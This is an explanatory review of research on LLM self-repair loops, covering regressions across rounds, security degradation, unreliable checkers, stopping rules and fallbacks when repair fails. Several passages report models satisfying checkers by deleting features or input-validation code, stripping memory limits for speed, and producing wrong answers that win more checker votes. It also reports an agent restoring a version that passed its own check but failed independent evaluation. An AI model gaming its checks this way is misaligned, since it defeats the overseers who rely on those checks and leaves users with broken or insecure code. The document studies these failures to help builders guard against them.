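The study recommends stopping after round 3. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first drafts to 83.1% in round 3, reached 83.4% in round 4 and fell to 82.6% in round 5. Regressions continued throughout, occurring in 29.5% of third rounds and 20.8% of fifth rounds.

However, the averages for different rounds cover different sets of files. A run ended once its file passed every check, so the number of files with results fell from 3,151 in round 1 to 1,029 in round 5, and those left were probably the harder ones. This could explain the small drop at the end. The data are stronger evidence that later rounds gained little than that they did harm. Both models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do less damage.

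### New features and repairs

Two other studies report worse results, but most of their rounds were not repairs. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed a security review and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times under each of four kinds of request. Chen and colleagues used a similar design with 24 small Python and Java programs. In their test of GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 runs ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with.

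| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Runs that ended with more vulnerabilities, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, with no stated goal | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

The percentages in the last column average 41.0%, slightly below the overall 43.7%, but the same requests were the most and least risky in both studies.

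Requests for features did worst partly because they add code, which can have new flaws. If a model adds password recovery and gets it wrong, the program is less secure, even though the old login may work as before. A repair should not need much new code, so the 52.8% is weak evidence of how often repairs go wrong. Performance requests are closer to regressions in the usual sense. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o made a program faster by removing the checks that kept it within its allotted memory.

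Shukla and colleagues' security requests most resemble repair, although the programs had no known vulnerabilities to fix. GPT-4o often added unnecessary layers of encryption or replaced standard security functions with its own versions. Only 27% of the rounds with security requests made a program more secure overall, and most of those were among the first three. The researchers recommend at most three rounds in a row without human review.

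The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the results section does not show the calculation, and a percentage increase cannot be calculated from a starting point of zero. The averages are clearer. Programs had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

Chen and colleagues' 43.7% figure counts vulnerabilities of every severity. When they tested three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, between 4.2% and 10.5% of runs ended worse than they began. The difference in models may partly explain the lower rates, but many of the vulnerabilities in the first test were probably minor.

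Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested more recent models on both new features and repairs. Ten coding agents each received sequences of 20 requests for changes to open-source Python projects. Hidden tests checked the new behavior and everything that had worked before. In 23% to 43% of the sequences, depending on the model, the agent caused a previously passing test to fail. In the agents' first attempts, this happened on about 2.5% of individual requests.

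The researchers then gave the agents one round to repair each failed request. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned only that its work had failed verification. In another, it also received the names of the failing tests.

| Model | Feedback | Failed requests repaired | Rounds that broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Failure only | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Names of failing tests | 44.5% | 12.0% |
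| GPT-6.1 Sol | Failure only | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Names of failing tests | 37.1% | 12.6% |

Better feedback led to more regressions because the agents changed more code, but it was still worth having. When Opus 5.5 had the test names, it made 3.7 repairs for every round that broke something, compared with 2.3 without them.

These repair rounds broke passing tests two to five times as often as the original requests did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents made repairs only where they had already failed once, and those were probably the harder parts of the code. The agents also started each repair in a new conversation, so they had to work out again how the code fitted together, which seems to have made them more likely to break it. When the researchers wrongly told GPT-5.6 Sol that some of its correct work had failed, its edits broke that work 2.0% of the time if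 it continued the old conversation and 7.0% if it started a new one.

Even a low rate of regressions per round adds up over a long project. In *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of extended maintenance work, most models completed fewer than 25% of tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. For most models, regressions became more frequent but smaller in later rounds, probably because the models met the easy requirements first and used more trial and error on the rest.

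### Why a security scanner can miss the damage

An obvious safeguard is to reject any version in which a scanner finds a new vulnerability. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others, testing each in 96 runs with GPT-5 Nano. They had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last versions of every program for hidden degradation, meaning the loss of some protection without triggering the scanner.

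| Rule for accepting a version | Runs with hidden degradation | Total lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| No new scanner findings | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests pass | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests pass and no new scanner findings | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| All four of Chen and colleagues' checks | 2.1% | 58,216 |

Scanners miss this kind of damage because they look for known patterns of bad code, and removing a protection often doesn't create one. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The program still built its database queries in the approved way, so the scanner found nothing wrong. In another, the model responded to a request for speed by replacing specific error handling with a block that silently ignored every error.

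It is less clear why the scanner rule would make hidden damage more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites, but the total number of changed lines was almost the same with and without the scanner. If the model could retry after a rejection, each retry would have been another chance to remove something the scanner doesn't check for.

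The increase, from 12 to 20 out of 96 runs, may also be due to chance. A gap that large would appear more than 10% of the time even if the scanner had no effect, and the rule that combined tests with the scanner showed no increase. The safer conclusion is that the scanner did not reduce hidden damage.

The drop to 2.1%, or two runs, is much harder to explain by chance. The full system requires that tests pass and that the scanner report no new findings, limits the size of each change, and checks that protected code is still there. It identifies protected code by looking for functions with names like "validate" or "sanitize", common defensive patterns, and code between user input and a risky operation. It would have caught the deletion of the validation function, because that function was on its list of protected code.

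This protection works only if the system recognizes what needs protecting, and it might miss a safeguard with an unusual name and structure. The result also comes from only one repairer, one judge and programs of at most 392 lines. The paper does not report how much hidden degradation occurs when each check is removed, so the separate effects of the size limit and the protected code are unknown.

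Some of the improvement came from making fewer changes, since a program can't get worse in a round that leaves it unchanged. The system rejected 39% of attempts and completed 77% of the requested tasks. Feedback about rejected attempts recovered part of the lost work. Retries succeeded 53% of the time with feedback and 23% without it.

### Large edits

In the cloud study, rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, while other rounds changed 54. Agyekum and Santos attribute 79% of the rounds with regressions to restructuring, which they define as changing the number of resource blocks by at least two or changing which resource types the file contains. When a model rewrites a whole block to fix one setting, it can easily lose another setting in the same block.

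The 79% doesn't show how much restructuring raises the risk of a regression, because the paper gives no comparable figure for rounds without one. An automatic classifier did the sorting, and nobody checked it against human judgment.

Chen and colleagues' results are a reason not to judge a repair by its size alone. Within each type of request, the correlation between lines changed and loss of security was only 0.07 to 0.16. Their full system also changed far more code than the combination of tests and scanner, yet did much less hidden damage. Small edits can be harmful too, since deleting a safety check may take only one line. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiments, replacing a single block broke correct programs more often than rewriting the whole file.

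A limit on edit size is easy to add, and it is safer if it caps added and deleted lines separately. Chen and colleagues' formula does this, but their pseudocode instead compares the lengths of the old and new versions. A model could replace 100 lines with 100 different ones and still pass the pseudocode's check.

A limit that is too tight would block some correct repairs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that needed edits in several places. Accuracy fell sharply as the necessary edits became more spread out. Claude Code and Codex reduced the number of failing tests on average, but Qwen Code and Gemini CLI added new failures.

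### Requirements that share the same text

Some requirements are hard to meet separately because they depend on the same words or lines of code. In the Mill Street notice, restoring "9 a.m." pushed the text over its 15-word limit. A spelling correction would have been much less likely to break the limit.

The cloud study offers some evidence of this coupling. If its 2,639 broad regressions had occurred independently, about 45% of rounds would have contained at least one. Only 24.8% did, so a round that broke one check tended to break several. Three checks on access permissions regressed 298, 297 and 291 times. These counts are so close that the same edits probably broke all three.

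Part of this grouping may come from the broad definition, which can count the same mixed result again in every round. The grouping is much weaker under the strict definition, where regressions occurred in 5.2% of rounds, compared with an expected 6.2%.

### Requirements the checker cannot see

A repairer can also satisfy the checker by giving up something the checker doesn't measure. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 code changes that each added a small feature. Three Claude models tried to repair each change five times, with and without findings from a commercial checker sold by Wynter's company. Often the easiest way to remove the violation was to delete the new feature.

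| Model | Feature removed, no checker | Feature removed, findings only | Feature removed, findings and a check for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Counting only violations would have greatly overstated how often the repairs succeeded. Without the check for deletion, the violation was gone in 86% to 100% of the runs that used the checker's findings, but only 54% to 85% of those runs ended with code that compiled and kept its feature.

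The deletion check looked only for missing or empty files, so it missed 21 repairs across the study in which a model kept a Python file but deleted the code in it that validated data. These deletions satisfied a rule about which parts of the program may depend on each other, but they removed the behavior that the change was meant to add.

Agents can also break their own earlier work because they lack evidence that anyone depends on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, nearly 90% of the regressions that broke a protected test affected something the same agent had built for an earlier request. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the project's history to see whether it had to preserve an existing feature's behavior. It found that the feature was only one commit old, concluded that nothing depended on it yet and redesigned it. The agent had written the feature itself in an earlier conversation,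 and two of the feature's hidden tests failed after the redesign.

Most loops give the repairer a list of what fails but not of what already works. Agyekum and Santos suggest, but did not test, locking the parts of a file that pass and warning the model when a check that used to pass now fails. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), repairs based on a model's own diagnosis broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, compared with 1.3% for repairs based on a deterministic diagnosis.

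## When should a loop stop?

A loop should stop when the next round is likely to break more than it repairs, or to improve the result too little to justify running it. Most loops estimate neither and instead rely on something easier to measure, such as the number of rounds so far or the size of the last edit.

| Stop when … | What the rule measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The loop reaches a fixed cap | Number of rounds | It cuts off runs that are still improving and keeps revising versions that are already right |
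| The checker accepts once | One verdict | A single false acceptance ends the loop |
| The checker accepts several times in a row | Repeated verdicts on one version | The verdicts can share a mistake, and a right version has to pass every time |
| Edits become small | Share of the text that changed | A stuck repairer also makes small edits, or none |
| The meaning stops changing | Distance between numerical summaries of two versions | The text can settle on a wrong answer |
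| A version comes back | Match with an earlier version | A drifting run never produces a match |
| Violations stop falling | Number or severity of violations | The route to a right version may pass through one that is no better |

Builders often combine these rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separate exits for success, reaching a step limit (typically 20 to 50), reaching a spending limit, and lack of progress. It counts only the checker's confirmation as success.

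### Waiting for the checker to accept

An accepted version is less likely to be right after a repair than at round 0, even if the checker is equally good, as with the repaired programs that Ahmed and colleagues tested. Suppose 700 of 1,000 drafts are right, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong versions and rejects 10% of right ones. At round 0 it accepts 630 right drafts and 60 wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted drafts are right. The other 310, of which only 70 are right, go to repair. If repair fixes 30% of the wrong drafts and breaks 5% of the right ones, about 139 are right afterward. The checker then accepts about 125 right versions and 34 wrong ones, so 78% of the versions accepted after repair are right.

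*FormalRx* (2026), a study of translating mathematics into the proof language Lean, found such a drop between round 0 and round 1 with both checkers it tested. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* recommends treating acceptance with caution.

A checker that seldom accepts can instead keep a loop running until it reaches its round limit. In *ASTRA* (2026), a system that writes diagnostic reports on support tickets, a judge accepted 6.8% of 987 first drafts, and 68.3% of the tickets used every round allowed. The judge measured whether a report covered the expected topics, not whether the diagnosis was right. Later rounds improved coverage slightly but made the reports less technically grounded.

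It also matters which checker decides when to stop. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had Qwen2.5 7B revise short Python programs three times in each of 900 runs, whether or not the program already worked. For each of several checkers, they then calculated what the loop would have returned if it had stopped when that checker first accepted the program.

| Who had to accept | Runs accepted | Wrong, among those accepted | Accepted and right, among all runs |
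|---|---|---|---|
| The repairer itself | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| A larger Qwen model | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% |
| The repairer and the visible tests | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| A separate set of tests | 78.8% | 0.0% | 78.8% |

The zero in the last row comes from only 30 exercises, and the tests used to judge which programs were right came from the same source as the checker's tests. On new exercises, the false acceptance rate could be as high as 9.5%.

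A loop is less likely to accept a wrong answer if the answer must pass several checks in a row. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop that accepts an Olympiad proof only if it passes five checks by a language model. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used the same pipeline and ended a run without an accepted proof after ten failed checks in a row or 30 iterations.

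If the checker's verdicts were independent, the one in the example above would pass a wrong proof five times in a row only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But it would pass a correct one five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and each false rejection sends a correct proof to the repairer. The Olympiad pipeline limits the harm by letting the repairer disagree with a complaint and clarify the wording instead.

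Verdicts are rarely independent, though, and repeating a deterministic check adds no information. Among wrong programs, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between two Qwen models' acceptances. At that correlation, two checkers that each accept 20% of wrong programs would both accept about 14% of them, compared with 4% if the checkers were independent. A DeepSeek model's mistakes had almost no correlation with those of the larger Qwen model. But at the same acceptance rate, 24% of the programs the DeepSeek model accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the larger Qwen model.

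### Waiting for the text to settle

*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, stops when two drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and the reviewer's score has changed by less than one point, or after three rounds. Its developers added the similarity test because the model sometimes responded to criticism with near-duplicate edits. They say the test forces substantive changes, but the rule they describe does the opposite, because near-duplicate edits end the loop sooner.

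Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares meanings instead of wording. A small model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the loop measures the distance between consecutive drafts:

dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the embedding of draft t, and the distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Shrivastava tested this on 60 questions that required combining facts from several passages. One instance of a model wrote answers and another instance criticized them, for up to six drafts.

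| Rule | Average drafts | Tokens, compared with six drafts | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write six drafts | 6.0 | | 0.670 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Always write three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Return the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Full method, with a judge scoring every draft | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| Pick the best draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

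The 38% saving was measured against a cap that was too high. A cap of three drafts saved more and scored about the same. Stopping after the first draft scored highest of the practical rules, although its lead could be due to chance. A rule that waited for the critic's approval never ended a run early, as we might expect from models that readily find faults in correct work.

The hindsight result suggests that the loop often wrote a better draft than the one it returned. However, the highest of several noisy scores will look good even if all the drafts are equally good, so the true gap is probably smaller than 0.115. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and judged the drafts. The questions had short answers that left little to improve, so longer documents might benefit more from revision.

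Matching exact answers is stricter than comparing meanings, but a repeated answer can still be wrong. Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026), in *TASR*, studied a question-answering loop that retrieves one more passage each round. In about 3% of runs, the model repeated a wrong answer before the passage with the right one had arrived. They therefore let the loop stop only if the repeated answer also had an estimated probability of at least 25% of being correct, which rescued about half of those runs. There is less reason to expect a late change of answer in a repair loop that receives no new information.

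Exact matching also needs to cover more than the last few steps, as ESLint's missed cycles showed. The agent software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the model a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row. Any different call restarts the count, so an agent that alternates between two calls would never trigger the reminder.

### Waiting for the score to stall

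In the Mill Street run, a loop that stopped the first time the number of violations did not fall would have returned the 16-word notice from round 2. If the loop had waited for two rounds without a fall, the notice would have passed.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses an error score from 0 to 1 instead of a count. Its system, built on GPT-4, calculates the score from how much five separate solutions disagree, the model's stated confidence in each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. The loop stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, when the answer returns to the one from two rounds earlier, or after three rounds. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version.

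On 440 reasoning tasks, CyberCorrect raised accuracy from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative. The stopping rule accounts for only part of this gain. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and removing the error detector lowered it by 7.4 points. CyberCorrect also used 14.7 model calls per task, while the best alternative used 6.2.

Wu, Liu and Shu report that their system reduced "overshoot", meaning corrections that make an answer worse, from 13.9% of tasks to 8.2%. But they count an overshoot whenever the system's own error score rises, so they would miss a right answer that became wrong while the score fell. The stopping rule also counts a change in error score from 0.80 to 0.78 as convergence, even though 0.78 still indicates a bad answer.

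The test also suited CyberCorrect, because most of the tasks contained one planted error of a type that the system can diagnose. Its lead over the best alternative was 6.2 points on this test but 3.2 on two public benchmarks.

### Estimating whether the current version is right

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* takes a more direct approach, called VRR-Stop. It estimates the probability that the current version is right and repairs only while that probability is below r/(r + d), the break-even point in the two-rate model. The loop works like this:

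1. Start with p, the share of first drafts that were right in earlier tests.
2. Check the current version and update p.
3. If p is at or above r/(r + d), stop and return the version.
4. Otherwise repair it, change p to p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r, and go back to step 2.

The update in step 2 uses Bayes' rule. If a is the probability of a false acceptance and m the probability of a false rejection, the new value of p is

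after an acceptance: p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

after a rejection: pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

With the earlier values of p = 0.70, a = 0.20, m = 0.10, r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the break-even point is about 0.857. One acceptance raises p to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91, which is above the break-even point, so the loop stops. One rejection lowers p to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23, so the loop makes a repair.

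The repair raises p from 0.23 to about 0.45. If the checker accepts the new version, p rises only to 0.78, still below the break-even point. An ordinary loop would stop here, but a loop following this rule would repair again. A second independent acceptance of the same version would raise p to 0.94, so checking again may be better than repairing again. In the experiments, the checker gave eight verdicts on every version, and the method combined them in a single update.

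### How well it worked

The experiments used small open models, mostly on grade-school mathematics. In a favorable setting, Qwen2.5 3B repaired 42% of wrong answers in the first round and broke 2% of right ones, so the break-even point was 0.954. In a deliberately mismatched setting, the repairer received a copy of the problem with altered numbers or conditions, while the checker used the original. The model repaired 32% of wrong answers and broke 79% of right ones, which lowered the break-even point to 0.289.

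The table gives the share of correct final answers. The last column is for a keep-best rule, VRR-Guard.

| Setting | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, favorable | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mismatched | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mismatched | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B, mismatched | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
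| Llama 3 8B, mismatched | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Tool use | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

In the mismatched setting with Qwen2.5 3B, VRR-Stop finished 60.6 points ahead of five forced repairs, mostly because the repairs did so much harm. It finished only 2.2 points ahead of no repair, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8. VRR-Stop was well ahead of no repair only in the favorable setting, where five forced repairs did even better.

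With Mistral, VRR-Stop did worse than no repair. Using the true error rates instead of estimates barely helped (0.467), so poor estimates can't be the main reason. The formula treats the eight verdicts as independent, so it probably overstates certainty when they share a mistake.

VRR-Stop also assumes that its rates stay the same from round to round. In another test, repair raised correctness from 0.45 to 0.87 by round 2, partly by completing answers that a length limit had cut short. The researchers then introduced the mismatch, and further repair lowered correctness to 0.12 by round 6. Because VRR-Stop used rates from the first round, it reached 0.693, well below the result of stopping every run at round 2.

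### Why acceptance can rise while correctness falls

If Q is the share of versions that are right, the checker accepts this share of all versions on average:

A = a + (1 − a − m)Q

If a and m stay constant and the checker is better than chance, acceptance and correctness rise and fall together. They can stop doing so when repair changes the kinds of error that remain. A repairer that uses the checker's error reports may remove the flaws the checker detects and leave or create others.

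Suppose 70% of versions are right and the checker has the same error rates as before. It then accepts 69% of all versions. If repair lowers the share of right versions to 60% but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that the checker accepts half of the wrong ones, the checker accepts 74% overall.

For example, one problem in the mismatched setting had a charge for every 10 minutes over 150 minutes. The first answer, $75, was right but received only four of eight votes. The repairer's copy of the problem had 17 minutes instead of 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which received six votes. In 55% of the 500 runs, a repair turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point, and 24% of these repairs won a majority of the votes.

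### When the checker can't tell right from wrong

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama 3 8B. The model accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes gave almost no information about which answers were right.

The method should have detected this, but it estimates the checker's error rates without labels. It splits answers into two groups by vote count and treats the group with more votes as correct. If right and wrong answers get similar numbers of votes, it can't reliably separate them. With 300 examples, it estimated Llama's false rejection rate at 7.7%, when the true rate was 60.9%. With only 120 examples, the estimate was closer, at 27%.

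A right answer typically got about three of Llama's eight votes. With the true error rates, three votes would leave the probability that the answer is right at about 0.80, where it started. With the estimated rates, the probability falls to about 0.002, because those rates imply that right answers almost always pass. The loop therefore sent right answers for repair, and the repairer broke 94% of them. Under the paper's own formula, only a low probability leads to repair, although its discussion describes the bad estimate as raising the probability.

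A small sample of answers labeled right or wrong would show how often the checker accepts each kind. If the rates are about the same, a builder shouldn't use the checker's verdicts to decide when to stop the loop.

### Keeping the best version

For such cases, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* proposes VRR-Guard, which needs no estimates. It starts with the first draft as the best version and replaces it only if a later version gets at least five more votes out of eight. When the rounds run out, it returns the best version instead of the last.

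If the first draft gets two votes, a later version needs seven to replace it. A first draft with four or more votes can't be replaced, because no other version can get more than eight. VRR-Guard therefore often behaves as if there were no repair. This helped with Llama, where it scored 0.793, but in the favorable setting it scored 6.5 points lower than forced repair. Without the margin, keeping the version with the most votes would have scored only about 0.34 with Llama, because the votes were mostly noise and most of the later versions were wrong.

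Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, found similar limits when a model converted images of tables into web code and revised the code for each table seven times. When two outputs differed, the judge still gave them the same score 37.5% to 49.1% of the time. On financial tables, returning the version with the highest score gave worse results on average than returning the first version. Requiring a revision to score higher by a set margin avoided this loss only when the margin was so large that the loop accepted no revisions. On a more varied set of documents, choosing by score achieved at most about 28% of the improvement that always choosing the best version would have given.

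Keep-best rules work better when tests provide the score. Gao and colleagues compared a loop that committed every revision with one that kept the last version to pass a set of tests. Committing every revision broke 13 of 135 programs that were correct at the start, while keeping the last passing version broke none. But keeping the last passing version also repaired fewer of the 135 programs that were wrong at the start, 93 compared with 100.

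A loop that restores an earlier version also has to discard any reports on other versions. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received a correct program with a failure report from an older, faulty version, it broke the program in 34 of 135 cases, compared with four when the report was on the current version.

### Setting a cap from a labeled sample

The best cap depends on the task, so a builder should measure it instead of copying one.

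1. Choose tasks like those the loop will handle. Run each one to a generous cap without stopping early, and save every version and verdict.
2. Label each version right or wrong, using people or tests that the loop doesn't use.
3. For each possible cap, work out which version the loop would have returned and how many rounds it would have run.
4. Multiply the share of right results by the value of a right result, then subtract the average number of rounds multiplied by the cost of a round. Choose the cap with the highest total.
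5. Confirm the choice on new tasks.

Suppose 70% of first drafts are right and a loop revises every output, with each round repairing 30% of the wrong outputs (r = 0.30) and damaging 5% of the right ones (d = 0.05). The first five rounds raise the share of right outputs by 5.5, 3.6, 2.3, 1.5 and 1.0 percentage points. If a right output is worth $1 and a round costs 3 cents per output, only the first two rounds pay for themselves, so the cap should be two rounds. If a right output is worth $10, the cap should be seven. If the damage rate is 15%, the first round lowers the share of right outputs, so the cap should be zero.

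Comparing totals is safer than stopping at the first round that isn't worthwhile, because gains don't always shrink steadily. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's repair rate on word counts rose.

Saved runs let a builder compare stopping rules without running the loop again for each one. *RubricRefine* (2026) used saved versions to reconstruct the results of different caps on the number of rounds, and found that the first refinement raised success by 17 points and later ones added little. For CyberCorrect, caps of one to four rounds gave accuracies of 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6%. If a rule changes what the repairer receives, for example by restoring an earlier version before the next repair, a builder has to test it in live runs.

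Cost can also enter the probability rule. If a round costs c and a right output is worth V, the loop should repair only when p is below

(r − c/V) / (r + d)

If each round costs 3 cents and a correct output is worth $1, the boundary falls from 0.857 to 0.771. The repaired version in the earlier example, which reached 0.78 after one acceptance, would then be good enough to return.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu apply the same idea to scores in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026). They ran three models for ten rounds on 50 programming tasks. They scored each program on correctness, speed and memory use, and kept the best one so far. Each round cost between 0.25 and 1 cent. They used these runs to estimate how much another round would improve a program with a given score, and calculated a score at which the loop should stop.

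The same threshold applies in every round, because the best score can't fall and the expected gain shrinks as that score rises. On 50 new tasks, this rule did better than any fixed cap from one to six rounds, for all three models and all four values the researchers assigned to quality. The best fixed cap was low at low values and rose as quality was worth more. But the scores came from running the programs, and the method doesn't account for a checker that accepts incorrect programs.

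Sample size matters most when repairs and damage nearly cancel out. If a round repairs ten of 200 outputs and breaks four, the net gain is 3 percentage points, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Fewer examples are enough when repairs far outnumber breakages, or the reverse. In an experiment with VRR-Stop, estimates from 50 labeled examples led to the same decision as the true rates 97.3% of the time, and estimates from 300 did so 99.7% of the time.

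## What should a pipeline do when repair fails?

When a loop stops without an accepted version, the pipeline can try a different kind of repair, ask a person, release what it has or release nothing. The best choice depends on why the repair failed, and a message that the loop reached its cap doesn't give the reason.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical signs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The repairer can't fix the problem | The same violation survives every round, but another model or a person can fix it | Start afresh or switch models |
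| The checker is wrong | It rejects a version known to be right, or changes its verdict on the same text | Correct the checker, then recheck every version |
| The requirements conflict | Each requirement passes in some version, but two never pass together | Ask whoever set the requirements |
| Information is missing | The repairer invents a detail, perhaps a different one each time | Ask for the detail |
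| A tool failed | The check crashes, times out or gives no verdict | Rerun the check without counting a failed repair |

When a repair fails, two quick tests help to show whether the checker is at fault. If the checker gives a different result when it runs again on the same version, the checker or its environment is unstable. If it rejects an example known to be right, someone needs to fix the checker before the loop makes any more repairs.

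The signs can mislead, though. Two requirements may never pass together because they conflict, or because the repairer is too weak to meet both. Failures also overlap, and reports in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* averaged 2.3 kinds of failure each. The 113 consecutive failures in that study came from a breakdown between two agents. One kept planning valid tests, but the other never returned code in a form the system could read.

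A pipeline should label checks that produce no verdict separately from failed checks, because otherwise it may send a correct version for repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), which classifies the checks coding agents run on their own work, has a separate category for checks that did not finish or gave nothing usable. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of formal proofs, retries temporary infrastructure failures instead of counting them as failed proofs. Some failures are permanent. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a few came from limits of the proof tool or from programs that were impossible to verify, so no repairer could have succeeded.

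A pipeline can also have a model diagnose the failure. *GRACE* (2026), a system that designs particle physics experiments, has a model choose among seven responses, including retrying, skipping the step, replanning, switching tools and escalating. This approach can handle failures nobody anticipated, but if the model misdiagnoses a failure, it chooses the wrong response.

### Trying again in a different way

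An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a system that searches for proofs of open mathematical problems. When a proof fails, one agent decides how much of the work to redo:

- If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, the system revises the proof.
- If the plan has gaps, it revises the plan and writes a new proof.
- If the whole approach is flawed, it makes a new plan from scratch.

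Each level has its own cap, so the search must end. An and colleagues separated planning from proving because models tended to switch plans at the first hard step instead of working through it. On two probability problems, the system found complete proofs only with separate planning. Two problems are too few to measure the benefit, but the result fits the tendency they describe.

Redoing less also preserves the parts that already work. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), another system for mathematical research, retries a section that fails its review without restarting the others. It looks for a new strategy only when the current one no longer offers a credible path to the result.

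The information the repairer gets about the failure also matters. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), small models carried out multi-step tasks and simple programs checked the results. Dubey restarted 55 failed runs with different prompts, each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
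| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The name of the failed check and the values involved | 36% |

Naming the failed check was the only method that clearly beat a plain retry after Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap between its 45% repair rate and the 36% rate for giving the values could easily be chance. But giving the values had no visible advantage, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

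Retries were useless when the tool itself was broken, because the agent got the same broken result. The best response was to stop early. With a rule for ending such runs, agents caught in a loop stopped at step 10 instead of step 30.

If fresh attempts by one model keep failing, a different model may be a better use of the money. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On 30 practice problems worth 210 points in total, doubling one version's first attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the score from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by a second version instead, for about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159, because the second version solved problems that the first could not.

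A pipeline can also switch methods. *VeriLogic* (2026) writes a formal proof to test whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. If the first proof and three repairs fail, it predicts the answer from ordinary reasoning instead. It does not automatically take the failure to mean that the answer is unknown. This is sensible, because the failure may only show that the model is bad at writing proofs.

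### Releasing an imperfect version

Sometimes the best available result is an earlier version that the checker rejected. In Moshkov and colleagues' practice test, the system's checker accepted proofs for 25 of the 30 problems, and those proofs earned 167 points. Submitting the highest-ranked rejected proof for each of the other five added 21 of a possible 35 points, raising the total to 188.

That may be too generous, because language models did the scoring. At the actual 2026 contest, model judges gave the system about 32 points and the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two proofs, which the official graders gave only one point each. Restored versions also need an independent check. In *DVBench* (2026), a test of agents that verify chip designs, one agent restored a saved version that passed its working check but failed the independent evaluation.

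If repair fails, the pipeline can release a version that misses only preferences, but not one that misses a hard requirement. In the Mill Street notice, the street and time are hard requirements. The 15-word limit is also hard if the sign has no room for more words, but it is a preference if the office just wants a short notice.

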